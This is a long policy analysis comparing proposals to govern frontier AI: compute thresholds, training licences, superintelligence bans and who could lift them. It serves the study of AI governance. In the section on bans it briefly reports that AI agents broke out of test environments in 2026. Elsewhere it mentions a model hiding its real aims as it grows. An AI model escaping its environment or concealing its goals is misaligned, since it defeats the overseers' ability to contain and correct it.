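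Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and called its compute threshold of 10^26 "an acceptable starting point", but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called the threshold an arbitrary proxy because some small models are dangerous and some large ones are not. Governor Gavin Newsom had made a similar point in 2024 when he vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047. He nevertheless signed SB 53 a year later, which makes more sense if the duties a threshold triggers matter as much as where it is set, since an unnecessary report burdens a developer much less than an unnecessary ban.

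New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. As signed, it imposes safety and reporting rules on developers of models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million of compute to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the definition of covered models may differ when the Act takes effect.

The cost test in the signed text can raise the effective compute threshold above 10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's price of about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, a model would reach $100 million only at around 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and the effective threshold would rise as computing got cheaper. But the signed text also covers a model distilled from one that meets both tests, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. SB 53 does not address distillation.

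### Aguirre's registry

Aguirre's registry of runs above 10^25 FLOP would apply to every company operating in the United States. Keep the Future Human describes the 2023 order as a slightly weaker version of this registry, but the order's threshold was ten times higher. It would have missed most of the large models of its day, including GPT-4, which was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

Aguirre's registry would cover training runs rather than products. In the EU, the duties fall on a company that places a model on the market. The Commission counts a model used only internally if the company needs it to provide a service to others, but a model kept purely for research could fall outside the rules. Aguirre's registry would include that model from the start. The registry would also have no revenue test and no procedure for a developer to have its model removed by arguing that it is harmless.

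The biggest difference is that whoever has custody of the hardware would also report to the agency how much computation the hardware had performed. If a data centre reported 5 × 10^25 FLOP for the year and nobody had registered a training run there, the agency would know to ask questions. The explanation could be innocent, because data centres also use a great deal of compute to run finished models. Under the existing laws, regulators have no such figure to compare with the developer's.

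### Before and after training

Before training, a regulator can learn that a run is coming, who is behind it and roughly how large it will be, but must rely on the developer's forecasts of the model's abilities. Under the EU's procedure, a developer who accepts that its model poses a systemic risk only has to send a compute estimate and the method used to calculate it. One who disputes this has good reason to add benchmark forecasts and design details. The Commission may therefore learn most, at this stage, about the models least likely to be dangerous.

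Developers could report even the number after training has ended. On a site as large as Colossus 2, a run could reach 10^25 FLOP in about six hours. A developer that fixed its training plan a week before such a run could notify several days after the run ended and still meet the two-week limit, although the Act also requires notification "without delay". The AI Office encourages developers to cooperate informally during training, which may give it more warning than the formal deadline does.

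California and New York do not require developers to give notice of a training run. Their laws produce information about how a company manages risk and the results of its model assessments. This information is more useful than a compute estimate for judging a finished model, but it gives a state no chance to prepare for the model or ask for precautions during training.

Aguirre's registry would give an authority the best view of who is training which models. The authority would learn little from the registry alone about whether those models were dangerous, and Aguirre relies on separate safety requirements for that.

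### How many models each line catches

The number of models above each threshold is uncertain because developers often keep their training compute secret. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024, only one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially reported training compute of at least 10^25 FLOP. Outside estimates put a few more models at that level, including GPT-4.

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the 10^25 threshold, from twelve developers. Seven of the developers were American, and they accounted for 26 of the models. Only xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore cut the number of American companies above it from seven to two.

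These counts are rough. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of those nine was for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It estimated many of the others from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It also found 22 models that were probably below 10^25 but could have been above it.

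The table compares these figures with two forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) covers only notable models, such as widely used or record-setting ones. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives 90% confidence intervals for the number of released models.

| Line | Where it applies | Models above it by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU guideline for general-purpose models | At least 324 | None given here |
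| 10^25 FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk; Aguirre's registry | About 33 | 103–306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10^26 FLOP | SB 53; RAISE Act as signed; the rescinded 2023 order | About 2 | Around 30 by the start of 2027; 45–148 by the end of 2028 |

None of these figures counts only the models with legal duties. They include some models that are not on sale in the EU and others that the revenue and cost tests exclude in the United States. Public lists also omit any model that its developer has kept secret. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, which should give a more reliable count for Europe than outsiders can produce from benchmark scores.

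## What would a licence to train require?

Four plans go further than the reporting laws and describe how a licence to train would work: ControlAI's briefs, MIRI's draft agreement, the Center for AI Policy's model bill and Aguirre's essay. (The Sanders–Casar bill in the US Congress would also introduce permits.) Lawfare notes that a licensing system could grant a single licence before development begins, with conditions for the rest of the model's life, or require several licences at different stages. Only MIRI's draft relies on one approval. The plans also differ on what a developer must show. Some require evidence that the model will be safe, while others require only evidence that the developer is following an approved procedure.

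### ControlAI's three licences

Under ControlAI's proposal, a developer would apply to a national regulator before training a model above 10^25 FLOP. Its American brief requires detailed plans for managing the risks of the model's development and intended use, including procedures for shutting the model down if the risk becomes unacceptable. In the version for other countries, these plans must match the commitments from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where governments agreed to identify which risks are unacceptable.

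The briefs don't say how good a plan has to be, but they do prohibit "unbounded" AI, meaning systems without a safety case. ControlAI describes a safety case as a robust argument for why the AI won't use its dangerous capabilities. The rule covers development as well as deployment, so a developer would need this argument before it had a model to test. The American brief garbles the rule so that, read literally, it allows a system only if nobody can make a safety case for it.

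Cloud companies and data centres with a compute licence would have to track their hardware and, much as banks do, check who their customers are. Their records would help the regulator notice a developer who rented enough chips for a large run but never applied for a training licence. *Governing Through the Cloud* makes the general case for such duties, arguing that compute providers can secure AI systems and keep records for regulators.

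ControlAI's longer plan, *A Narrow Path*, also relies on compute providers in an emergency, when the authorities could call on the provider or the developer to shut a model down. One reader pointed out that a shutdown would be expensive for either company, which might make them slow to act. The reader suggested giving the regulator a shutdown switch and letting companies sue for damages if it acted needlessly.

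A company that builds a product on a licensed model would declare the product's purpose and sector. Approval would be automatic if the product closely resembled an already licensed one and added no significant capabilities. A second customer-service chatbot built on the same model would probably qualify, but it would still need any approvals its industry requires. ControlAI wants this licence because a company might otherwise train a dangerous general-purpose model and seek approval for only one narrow use of it.

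The regulator's expert board could order the shutdown of any model or application. A developer that broke the prohibitions could lose its licences, have its AI systems deleted and face criminal charges. *A Narrow Path* would let regulators go further by firing teams, or by dissolving a company and auctioning its assets. The briefs set no deadline for deciding a licence application and describe no appeal process, so a company couldn't tell from them how long its chips might sit idle.

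### Two inspectors and a list of approved methods

Under Article IV of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, a government must report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in its territory to the agreement's technical body before the run starts. The report must include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of total FLOP. The technical body can ask for more documents and can refuse the run if its staff don't get enough access to the data. It also approves in advance a set of small changes the developer may make during training.

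Inspectors from the United States and China must then approve the run in writing and be present on site. Either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. They check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the technical body. The whitelist covers almost everything that shapes a model during training, such as its architecture, the selection of its data and the algorithms that adjust its parameters.

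The whitelist also helps enforce the draft's restrictions on research, because an unfamiliar technique in the code would be evidence that someone had been working on better algorithms. But a developer who found a safer way to train models could not use it above 10^22 FLOP until the technical body added it to the list.

During training, the technical body can monitor the run and request checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model). If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. A country that discovers an unapproved run must report it and stop it. The draft presumes that anyone who trains without authorisation and in breach of the limits is trying to build superintelligence.

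The approval mainly confirms that a training run is what the developer says it is, because Scher and colleagues expect models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP not to be dangerous with current algorithms. Developers don't have to show that their models will be safe. But following every step doesn't entitle a developer to approval, since Article IV doesn't limit inspectors' grounds for refusal.

This procedure is burdensome for small runs. At the price that Heim and Koessler assumed, 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so flying in inspectors from two countries would cost more than the training. The draft reduces the problem by concentrating chips in a limited number of declared facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous access and could handle many runs. The technical body could also presume approval for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving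 vehicles.

### The four permits in the Responsible Advanced AI Act

The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill has the longest list of things a developer would have to submit. In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi went through the bill section by section and supported its core ideas, but thought many of its requirements were too vague.

The bill uses compute only to decide which developers must register. Anyone whose final training run will use at least 10^24 FLOP must give a new federal agency a plan that includes the maximum compute, the model's purpose and the location of the training. The plan must also include the model's final benchmark scores, which Zvi found odd to request before training. The developer must then test the model every month. If it reaches 80% on any benchmark listed in the bill, the developer must stop training and report it. The model then moves into the "high-concern" tier, the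 first to require a permit, so a developer could be well into an expensive run before learning that it needs permission to finish.

A high-concern system needs four permits: one for the hardware, one for training, one for possessing the model's parameters and one for deployment. Each permit covers a particular system, and a substantial change requires a new application. For the training permit, the agency scores the developer on:

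- the maximum abilities it intends the model to have, and its explanation of why they are safe
- its theory of how those abilities will develop during training, and its plan for stopping if the theory turns out wrong
- its compute budget and schedule
- its protection against intruders and against the model escaping during training
- its plan for keeping its own staff and the government informed.

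The agency also scores the developer's insurance, resources and reputation, but the bill doesn't specify a passing score. Zvi worried that a company could gather expensive hardware, do as well as it could on every item and still not know what would get it approved.

The agency appoints a panel of three randomly selected judges, who decide within 60 days with help from private technical evaluators. A developer can appeal to a board and then to the courts. Zvi thought this was backwards, because appeals exist to protect the innocent, while the worst mistake here would be to approve a dangerous model. The bill offers some protection against that mistake. Jules Robins, another reader whom Zvi quotes, noted that a second official can contest the agency head's decisions if they are not cautious enough.

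Applications for specialised systems, such as weather forecasting and fraud detection, could use a fast-track form of less than two pages. Robins saw a possible loophole in judging models by their purpose, because the best way to predict supply and demand might be to train a model that forecasts events worldwide, and such a model would have very broad abilities.

Developers who trained a model after the agency had refused a permit could go to prison for 10 to 25 years. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit would be only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. Zvi pointed out that this creates bad incentives, because a developer who expects a refusal might do better not to apply.

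The president could also suspend permits for up to a year in an emergency. Green-Lowe, who was the Center for AI Policy's executive director, defended the emergency powers in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, saying they would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

A year later the organisation published a narrower bill, the Responsible AI Act. Under the bill, independent auditors would certify that a developer's safeguards were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and a federal office would review the audit before issuing a deployment permit (Center for AI Policy, 2025). The bill exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training. At Heim and Koessler's price, $1 billion would buy about 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. If the exemption counts only the cost of compute, a developer could train any model allowed under Aguirre's cap without needing this permit.

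### Aguirre's safety plans and safety cases

Aguirre would require developers only to register a system before training if it is strong in two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and intelligence). For a system strong in all three, they would need an approved safety and security plan before training. Many of today's leading models would probably need an approved plan, since companies sell them as general-purpose agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

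Developers must meet most of the requirements before release. According to the appendixes of Keep the Future Human, a system strong in two of the three properties needs a safety case showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. Authorities must approve the safety case wherever people can use the model, so a developer could win approval at home and be refused abroad. The system also needs independent audits, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, both from the outside and with access to its inner workings. A system strong in all three properties needs a safety case that guarantees such a limit on risk. It must also have a kill switch that nobody can remove, be aligned with human values and withstand attempts at misuse.

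Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* is inconsistent about how much a developer must prove before training. The main text, in *How to not build AGI*, calls for quantitative guarantees of safety, security and controllability before top-tier systems are developed. The appendixes require only an approved plan at that stage and leave the guarantee until deployment. The main text fits better with Aguirre's warning against building systems first and judging their safety later. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, it will be under enormous pressure to use it, and someone might leak or steal it.

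Aguirre's plan requires large clusters to get regular permission. Each authorisation could cover only a set amount of computation, so the authority could also stop a model by not renewing its authorisation. With ControlAI's licences, the regulator would have to issue an order and rely on somebody to obey it.

### Does the developer have to prove safety?

ControlAI and Aguirre come closest to requiring proof, though at different times. MIRI requires none, and the 2024 bill uses a score instead.

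| Plan | What the developer must show before training | What it must show before release |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Risk and shutdown plans, and an argument that the model won't use dangerous capabilities | The same argument for the finished model; a declared purpose for each application |
| MIRI, Article IV | Approved techniques, full code and data, and a compute estimate | Nothing further, though the technical body can demand the model |
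| Responsible Advanced AI Act, high-concern tier | A good enough score on its plans, forecasts and explanation of safety | A good enough score on several criteria, including evidence of robust alignment |
| Aguirre, systems strong in all three properties | An approved safety and security plan | A guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and a set of required safeguards |

Requiring developers to prove safety takes a test that everyone accepts, and none exists. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can confidently predict an AI's abilities before training, and that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They therefore reject licensing as an answer to superintelligence and would use approvals only for training runs they already expect to be fairly safe. If they are right, a regulator who honestly applied ControlAI's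 rule to a much more powerful model would have to refuse every application, which would amount to a ban.

A developer could also gather the evidence in stages. Avin's *AI Regulation* sets out such a process in a flowchart. A developer planning a high-risk model first gets permission from a national regulator or a recognised peer-review process. Next, an auditor reviews the developer's initial risk assessment. The developer then trains a small version, sends it to outside evaluators, and trains larger versions only if the small one shows no unexpected dangerous behaviour. Evaluators receive checkpoints along the way, and the developer stops if an unexpected risk appears.

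With this process, a safety case written before training has to show much less, because each version provides evidence about the next. The process wouldn't help if a model began to hide its real aims at a certain size and the smaller versions had shown no sign of it. Avin lists this among the threats the process does not address.

Regulators could also examine companies instead of individual models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes rules for developers that spend more than a certain amount a year on AI research or computing. These rules would often focus on the developer's procedures. A company might then face one continuing review instead of a new application for each model. But the regulator would have less opportunity to stop a particular training run, and the main reason for a training licence is to make that possible.

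### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was an early supporter of licensing. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, he asked Congress for a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice also backed licensing, through a tiered federal system like one that Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed.

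Altman's support made opponents suspicious. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* argues that compliance costs discourage new companies from entering a market. An established company with billions of dollars can afford those costs, so it may gain from rules that its smaller rivals can't meet.

How far this applies depends on the licence's threshold. ControlAI's training licence would not affect a start-up with a small model, because it covers runs above 10^25 FLOP, which cost millions of dollars. The compute licence would affect smaller companies, because at MIRI's price for H100s, a cluster large enough to need a licence would cost roughly $3 million, which a small cloud company could afford. Of the three, MIRI's approval procedure would affect small developers most, because it starts with runs that cost thousands of dollars.

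The 2024 bill exempts research, open-source and fast-track applications from fees, but scoring applicants on resources and reputation could hurt newcomers much more than a fee would. Zvi thought the score could lead the agency to lock out new companies, or to refuse someone like Elon Musk because officials disliked him. But Zvi also saw that if everyone who meets the written rules gets a permit, the rules have to be strict enough to stop a company determined to get around them, which makes them harder on everyone else.

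Companies could also gain influence over the regulator. The 2024 bill bars the regulator's senior officials from owning AI stocks and excludes anyone who has worked for a frontier developer in the previous three years. Officials who leave may not lobby for three years. Zvi worried that these limits might be too harsh, and they would exclude many of the people who know most about training large models.

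ControlAI's regulator would depend on fees from the companies it oversees, as the Food and Drug Administration does. ControlAI hopes this will encourage prompt decisions. Relying on fees is riskier in AI than in medicine because so few companies train models large enough to need a licence. Losing one or two of the largest could seriously reduce the regulator's budget.

### Protecting trade secrets

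MIRI's procedure creates the greatest risk to trade secrets, since American companies would have to show their code and data to Chinese inspectors, and Chinese companies would have to show theirs to American inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information and that the United States would give up its technological lead under the agreement.

The draft would let staff see data only under supervision, with a log of what they looked at. They could review it at the training site or through a secure system, and inspectors could not take away any data or storage devices. These rules would make it hard to copy a dataset, but they can't stop an expert from remembering an idea.

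The whitelist limits the damage somewhat, because the technical body would already know about every technique a developer was allowed to use. A company's choice and preparation of training data, and the details of how it combined the approved techniques, could still be valuable.

Aguirre's hardware controls would reveal much less, because chips could report how much computation they performed without giving anyone direct access to the data or the model. But this information could only show that a developer was staying under a compute limit. To approve a safety case, Aguirre's auditors would also need to look inside the model.

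### Licences and American law

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and American courts are very suspicious of such rules.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think that a licensing system would probably survive a court challenge, but they acknowledge that the law is unsettled. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft. The paper discusses the case of Bernstein, an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s without the government licence that the law required. A district court treated software as speech. By the paper's account, the appeal court did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine and does not communicate with people. The case never reached the Supreme Court.

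Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its trained parameters. Even if courts treated model development as speech, they would probably allow an approval system with proper procedures. A ban on publishing AI research would be much harder to defend, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

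They see administrative law as the larger obstacle, because Congress would have to pass a new law and an agency's ordinary procedures might be too slow for AI. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* largely agrees that a new law would be needed. The 2024 bill is meant to solve both problems. It states that Congress intends to give the agency broad authority, and it allows urgent safety rules to take effect without the usual waiting period.

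Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had seen in his career. Zvi defended most of it but agreed that one clause went too far. Under that clause, if Congress rejected a rule, the agency could change one important number by 20% and treat the result as a new rule.

These proposals have not been enacted, but the American government has begun to control the release of models without a licensing law. In June 2026 the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress describes the result as "de facto licensing", carried out in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in August that the administration was regularly blocking releases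 on unspecified criteria.

This strengthens the argument for a licensing law, even for people who distrust regulators. A developer who applied under the 2024 bill would have a list of criteria, a 60-day deadline and a right of appeal. Companies facing an informal veto can't count on any of these. Because the government's interventions concern finished models, they do little to prevent the theft or internal misuse of a dangerous one.

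### Would the system work in China?

*A Narrow Path* calls for national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". A reviewer who tested the plan against Chinese politics thought this was unrealistic. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and can come under pressure from the central government, local officials and powerful companies. The reviewer feared the regulators might begin by following the rules, then accept a little under-reporting, and eventually overlook a company close to superintelligence.

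Local governments in China could obstruct enforcement of the licences even if the central government wanted it. Officials benefit from growth and investment in their own regions, so they may protect a successful local company. During China's 2013–2017 national plan to reduce air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspection teams. AI companies could receive the same protection, as some provinces already have a favoured "regional champion", such as iFlytek in Anhui.

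The reviewer also expected companies to look for loopholes. A developer might train several models, each below the threshold, pass an audit and then merge them into a more powerful one. Internal safety committees would be unlikely to prevent this in a very competitive industry with weak legal liability. China could also lose interest in the agreement once it could make enough of its own advanced chips, because it would then have less to lose by leaving.

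The reviewer did not rule out an agreement with China, and suggested that the United States and its leading AI companies might currently be the greater obstacle. China's civil nuclear industry is a better model for such an agreement than an independent regulator would be. China's nuclear authorities operate within Party-led ministries, but they have technical expertise and work alongside inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI agreement could similarly rely on competent staff, central control and outside verification.

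MIRI's draft doesn't depend on an independent Chinese regulator, because American inspectors would have to approve every declared run in China. But they could approve only the runs they knew about, and a local government that wanted to protect its AI company would have good reason to hide a run.

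## What does the top tier forbid, and who can lift the ban?

MIRI's draft, Aguirre's essay and the two proposals from 2023 ban training above a compute cap, while ControlAI bans particular abilities and behaviours. The caps differ in size. Some plans would let people keep using models that already exceed the cap, while others would make running them illegal. Depending on the plan, the power to lift the ban belongs to a single agency, to two governments or to every country that signed.

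### New training under MIRI's draft

Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, and a developer might build such a system by accident. Unlike the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which covers only lasers specifically designed to blind people, the draft is meant to cover accidents too. It therefore also bans activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and Article IV sets numerical limits for part of this ban.

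The ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP covers any process that adjusts a model's parameters, whether a company or a government carries it out. Running a finished model doesn't adjust its parameters, so people could keep using the versions of ChatGPT that existed when the agreement took effect. But if inspectors couldn't verify that a data centre's chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off. Prompting doesn't adjust parameters either, so a new prompting method could make an old model more capable without breaking the ban. Scher and colleagues want the technical body to watch for this.

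Article VIII also restricts research into methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across unmonitored sites, and the design of better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this research and monitor the rest. Member countries could not fund, teach or publish the banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

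The technical body can make exceptions to the ban on large runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe, and these runs can exceed 10^24 FLOP. For example, a group of hospitals might get permission to train a very large model on medical scans, while training a chatbot with the same amount of compute would be illegal. The United States or China could veto any exception.

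The draft gives no test for what counts as safe and sets no upper limit on an authorised run, so much would depend on the Director-General. The loophole that Robins saw in the 2024 bill could reappear here, because the best model for a specialised task may have very broad abilities.

### Why older models have their own limit

Any ban that starts below the training compute of existing models needs a rule for people who train those models further. If the original training counted, Llama 3.1 405B would already be at 38 times MIRI's cap before anyone began to adapt it.

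If the general cap counted only new training, a company could add almost 10^24 FLOP to an old model, enough to turn it into a much stronger reasoning model. The separate limit of 10^23 FLOP prevents this. At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a run at that limit costs about $70,000.

The agreement's text applies the limit to all post-training, but according to the commentary, the limit is meant for models from before the agreement. It is unclear, then, whether a developer could train a new model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and add another 2 × 10^23 in post-training, for a total below the main cap.

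The definitions also don't specify whether compute from separate runs is added together. A developer could train an old model with another 9 × 10^21 FLOP, which needs no approval, and repeat this a hundred times. All hundred runs would take about 1.8 years on 16 H100s, assuming 8-bit training at 50% utilisation as Scher and colleagues do. On a larger cluster, inspectors would have a good chance of noticing. A clear rule on adding up runs would still be safer.

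The treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) bans possessing or using anything above the cap, so older models don't require a separate limit. Governments could enforce part of this ban by making companies cut off online access to a model, which the treaty gives as an example of an emergency response. They could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The treaty also bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they take.

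### Have states accepted limits below what they already had?

Scher and colleagues cite three arms-control treaties as precedents for their cap. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. This treaty is the most similar of the three to MIRI's draft in structure, because it restricted new tests but not existing weapons, much as the draft restricts new training but not existing models.

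But the 1974 treaty limited the explosive power of a bomb, which is itself the danger. A 150-kiloton explosion does as much damage today as it did then, while training with 10^24 FLOP produces more capable models as methods improve. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree on a numerical limit, but not that they would agree on one that measures the danger only indirectly.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supports a cap below existing levels more directly. Its limits on warships forced the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of their largest ships, which the treaty listed by name. MIRI asks for less in one respect, since nobody would have to delete a model. That may be an advantage, because a rival can watch a battleship being broken up but can't be sure that every copy of a model has been deleted. The naval treaty is therefore a better precedent for the draft's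 controls on chips than for a ban on possessing models, like Miotti's.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads. Each had to phase out more than 4,000, a cut of roughly 40%. MIRI's cap for new models is less than 1% of the compute used to train the largest models of mid-2025, so START I is a precedent for going below current levels but not for a drop this large. START I also involved hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

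None of the three treaties had to bind every country. The naval treaty had five parties, and the two nuclear treaties each began with two. MIRI's ban, by contrast, would fail if any capable country stayed out and ignored it.

The nuclear test ban of 1963, a fourth treaty that Scher and colleagues mention in a discussion of chips, could be a precedent for a higher cap. It left underground tests legal because they were difficult to detect. MIRI acknowledges that a 10^26 run on 100,000 chips is much easier to notice than a 10^24 run on 1,000. Negotiators who followed the 1963 example might begin by banning only the runs they were sure to catch.

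### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre avoids the problem of existing models by setting the cap above them. When Keep the Future Human came out in early 2025, nobody had trained a system with as much as 10^27 FLOP. The ban covers use as well as training, so a company that trained a model above the cap before the law took effect would have to stop running it.

The essay's appendixes apply the 10^27 FLOP cap to the training of a model, but its main text applies the cap to all the computation behind any single output, including the training of every model that contributed to it. Suppose a company trains two models with 6 × 10^26 FLOP each. Both would be legal under the appendixes, but an answer that drew on both would be illegal under the main text, because their training adds up to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP.

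The second cap limits the speed at which a model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. A model far below the training cap would still be illegal if it ran faster than this, and legal again once its operator slowed it down. Aguirre's definitions count models that feed their results to one another as one system, so a company couldn't get around the limit by dividing a very fast system into several slower ones. Separate copies that never exchange results would presumably count separately, although the essay doesn't discuss this case.

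Aguirre's caps have no exceptions for medicine or other special purposes. The main text applies them to any AI, so a weather model above 10^27 FLOP would be illegal. The table of risk tiers is less clear. It describes the top tier as models that "also" exceed a cap, which could mean the caps ban only models already strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence.

Anything below the caps stays legal if it meets its tier's requirements. Aguirre admits that caps this high are unlikely to prevent AI that matches human experts in every field, and even AI at that level could do great damage. The caps are meant to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence, and Aguirre relies on liability and safety standards to address other risks.

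### Bans on abilities and behaviour

ControlAI's bans apply to AI systems of every size. The ban on escaping from a designated environment is especially broad, since it can cover even authorised access to outside systems if the regulator considers that access unsafe by design.

These bans are harder to enforce in advance than a compute cap. A regulator can check compute before and after a run, but someone has to test the finished model to find out whether it has a banned ability. If the model is too small to need a licence, the regulator may not know it exists until a whistleblower or an accident reveals it. ControlAI's expert board could then order a shutdown, but this would do little about copies that people had already downloaded.

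Some of the bans would be much easier to enforce than others. An escape is a distinct event that usually leaves traces. When agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments in summer 2026, a regulator with the powers ControlAI proposes could have treated the escapes themselves as violations. It would not have had to argue, as the European Commission may, about whether research is exempt. The ban on AI that surpasses human intelligence "in general tasks" would be far harder to apply, because a model can be much better than people at some tasks and worse at others, and the brief doesn't say how to weigh them.

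The ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems conflicts with how companies already work. AI models were writing 80% of Anthropic's code by mid-2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, and Infobae reported in October that the share for September was over 90%. If some of that code helps train the next model, a strict reading of the ban would make that use illegal.

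*A Narrow Path* has the same rule. One reader wanted to drop it because they thought it addressed few additional threats and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. One of the plan's creators pointed to the detailed policy for enforcing the rule in the plan's first phase and asked whether the reader still found it too onerous.

Despite these problems, a ban on abilities has an important advantage over a cap, because it would not need revising if a new method made it possible to build a dangerous model with very little compute. Aguirre also suggests forbidding some kinds of AI outright, including systems that replicate or improve themselves or are designed to escape.

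*Keep the Future Human* notes that a company can usually get around a national ban by moving abroad. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, has since called for an international ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Miotti argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity.

### Lifting the ban

| Plan | Who can lift the ban | On what grounds |
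|---|---|---|
| Horizon threshold, 2023 | A supermajority of an expert board, plus every member country | A convincing safety case for one particular run |
| Miotti treaty draft, 2023 | The new international agency | Compelling evidence that it can safely build human-level AI and superintelligence |
| ControlAI briefs, 2025 | No procedure given | None given |
| Aguirre, 2025 | An international agency, in discussion with member countries | Safety, for example at the level of "provable safety guarantees" |
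| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | The United States and China together | Open to negotiation |

The Horizon threshold is in effect a very strict licence. A developer who wants to exceed it must convince a supermajority of the expert board that its safety mechanisms are adequate, and then the representatives of the member countries must agree unanimously. Approval covers a single run and leaves the threshold in place. The proposal doesn't say how large the supermajority has to be, but unanimous agreement is probably harder to get. Any country could block a run, even just to hold back a rival, and each new member would add another possible veto.

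Under Miotti's treaty, the agency that decides whether to lift the cap would also research how to control very powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. The treaty doesn't specify whether the agency may exceed the cap to gather the evidence it needs.

Aguirre's agency could lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms, but it would need much stronger reasons to raise them. No developer can offer a proof of safety for today's large models, so the caps would stay for a long time if the agency took that standard literally. Aguirre does not expect them to last forever. *Keep the Future Human* leaves open whether humanity should eventually build more powerful AI, but only after people understand the technology deeply and have held a global discussion.

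In MIRI's draft, the technical body could raise the 10^24 threshold unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Removing the ban would require an amendment supported by both countries. According to MIRI's summary, a conference would review the agreement every three years. Other members could attend and recommend amendments but would have no vote unless they joined the Executive Council, so the United States and China could lift the ban over everyone else's objections.

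Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- a strong field of alignment research that has successfully solved problems for years
- a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on the misuse and spread of AI
- a single, globally monitored development project that proceeds cautiously.

World leaders might add conditions of their own, such as a plan for dealing with mass unemployment. These conditions appear in the explanation of the agreement rather than in its articles, so they would not bind anyone. A different proposal would start with a fixed period of restrictions and a new organisation, which would use that time to work out when development could safely resume.

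Meeting MIRI's conditions would take research, and the ban would limit what researchers could study. They could work on old models, train new ones below the cap, and apply for a safety carve-out for anything larger. Critics of a long halt object that AI systems somewhat more powerful than today's might speed up safety research considerably, and that over several decades a country could abandon the agreement before the research was finished.

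Scher and colleagues reply that early systems of this kind might not be aligned, or might not solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

A country couldn't escape the ban by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such threats can fail. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to continue its weapons programme, and later sanctions did not stop it.

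## Which bills before legislatures combine permits and bans?

The clearest example is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would ban one class of AI and require a licence for another. Other bills contain only part of that design. For example, a British bill would ban superintelligence, and a 2025 American bill would require developers to put their largest models through government tests before selling them. None of these bills has become law.

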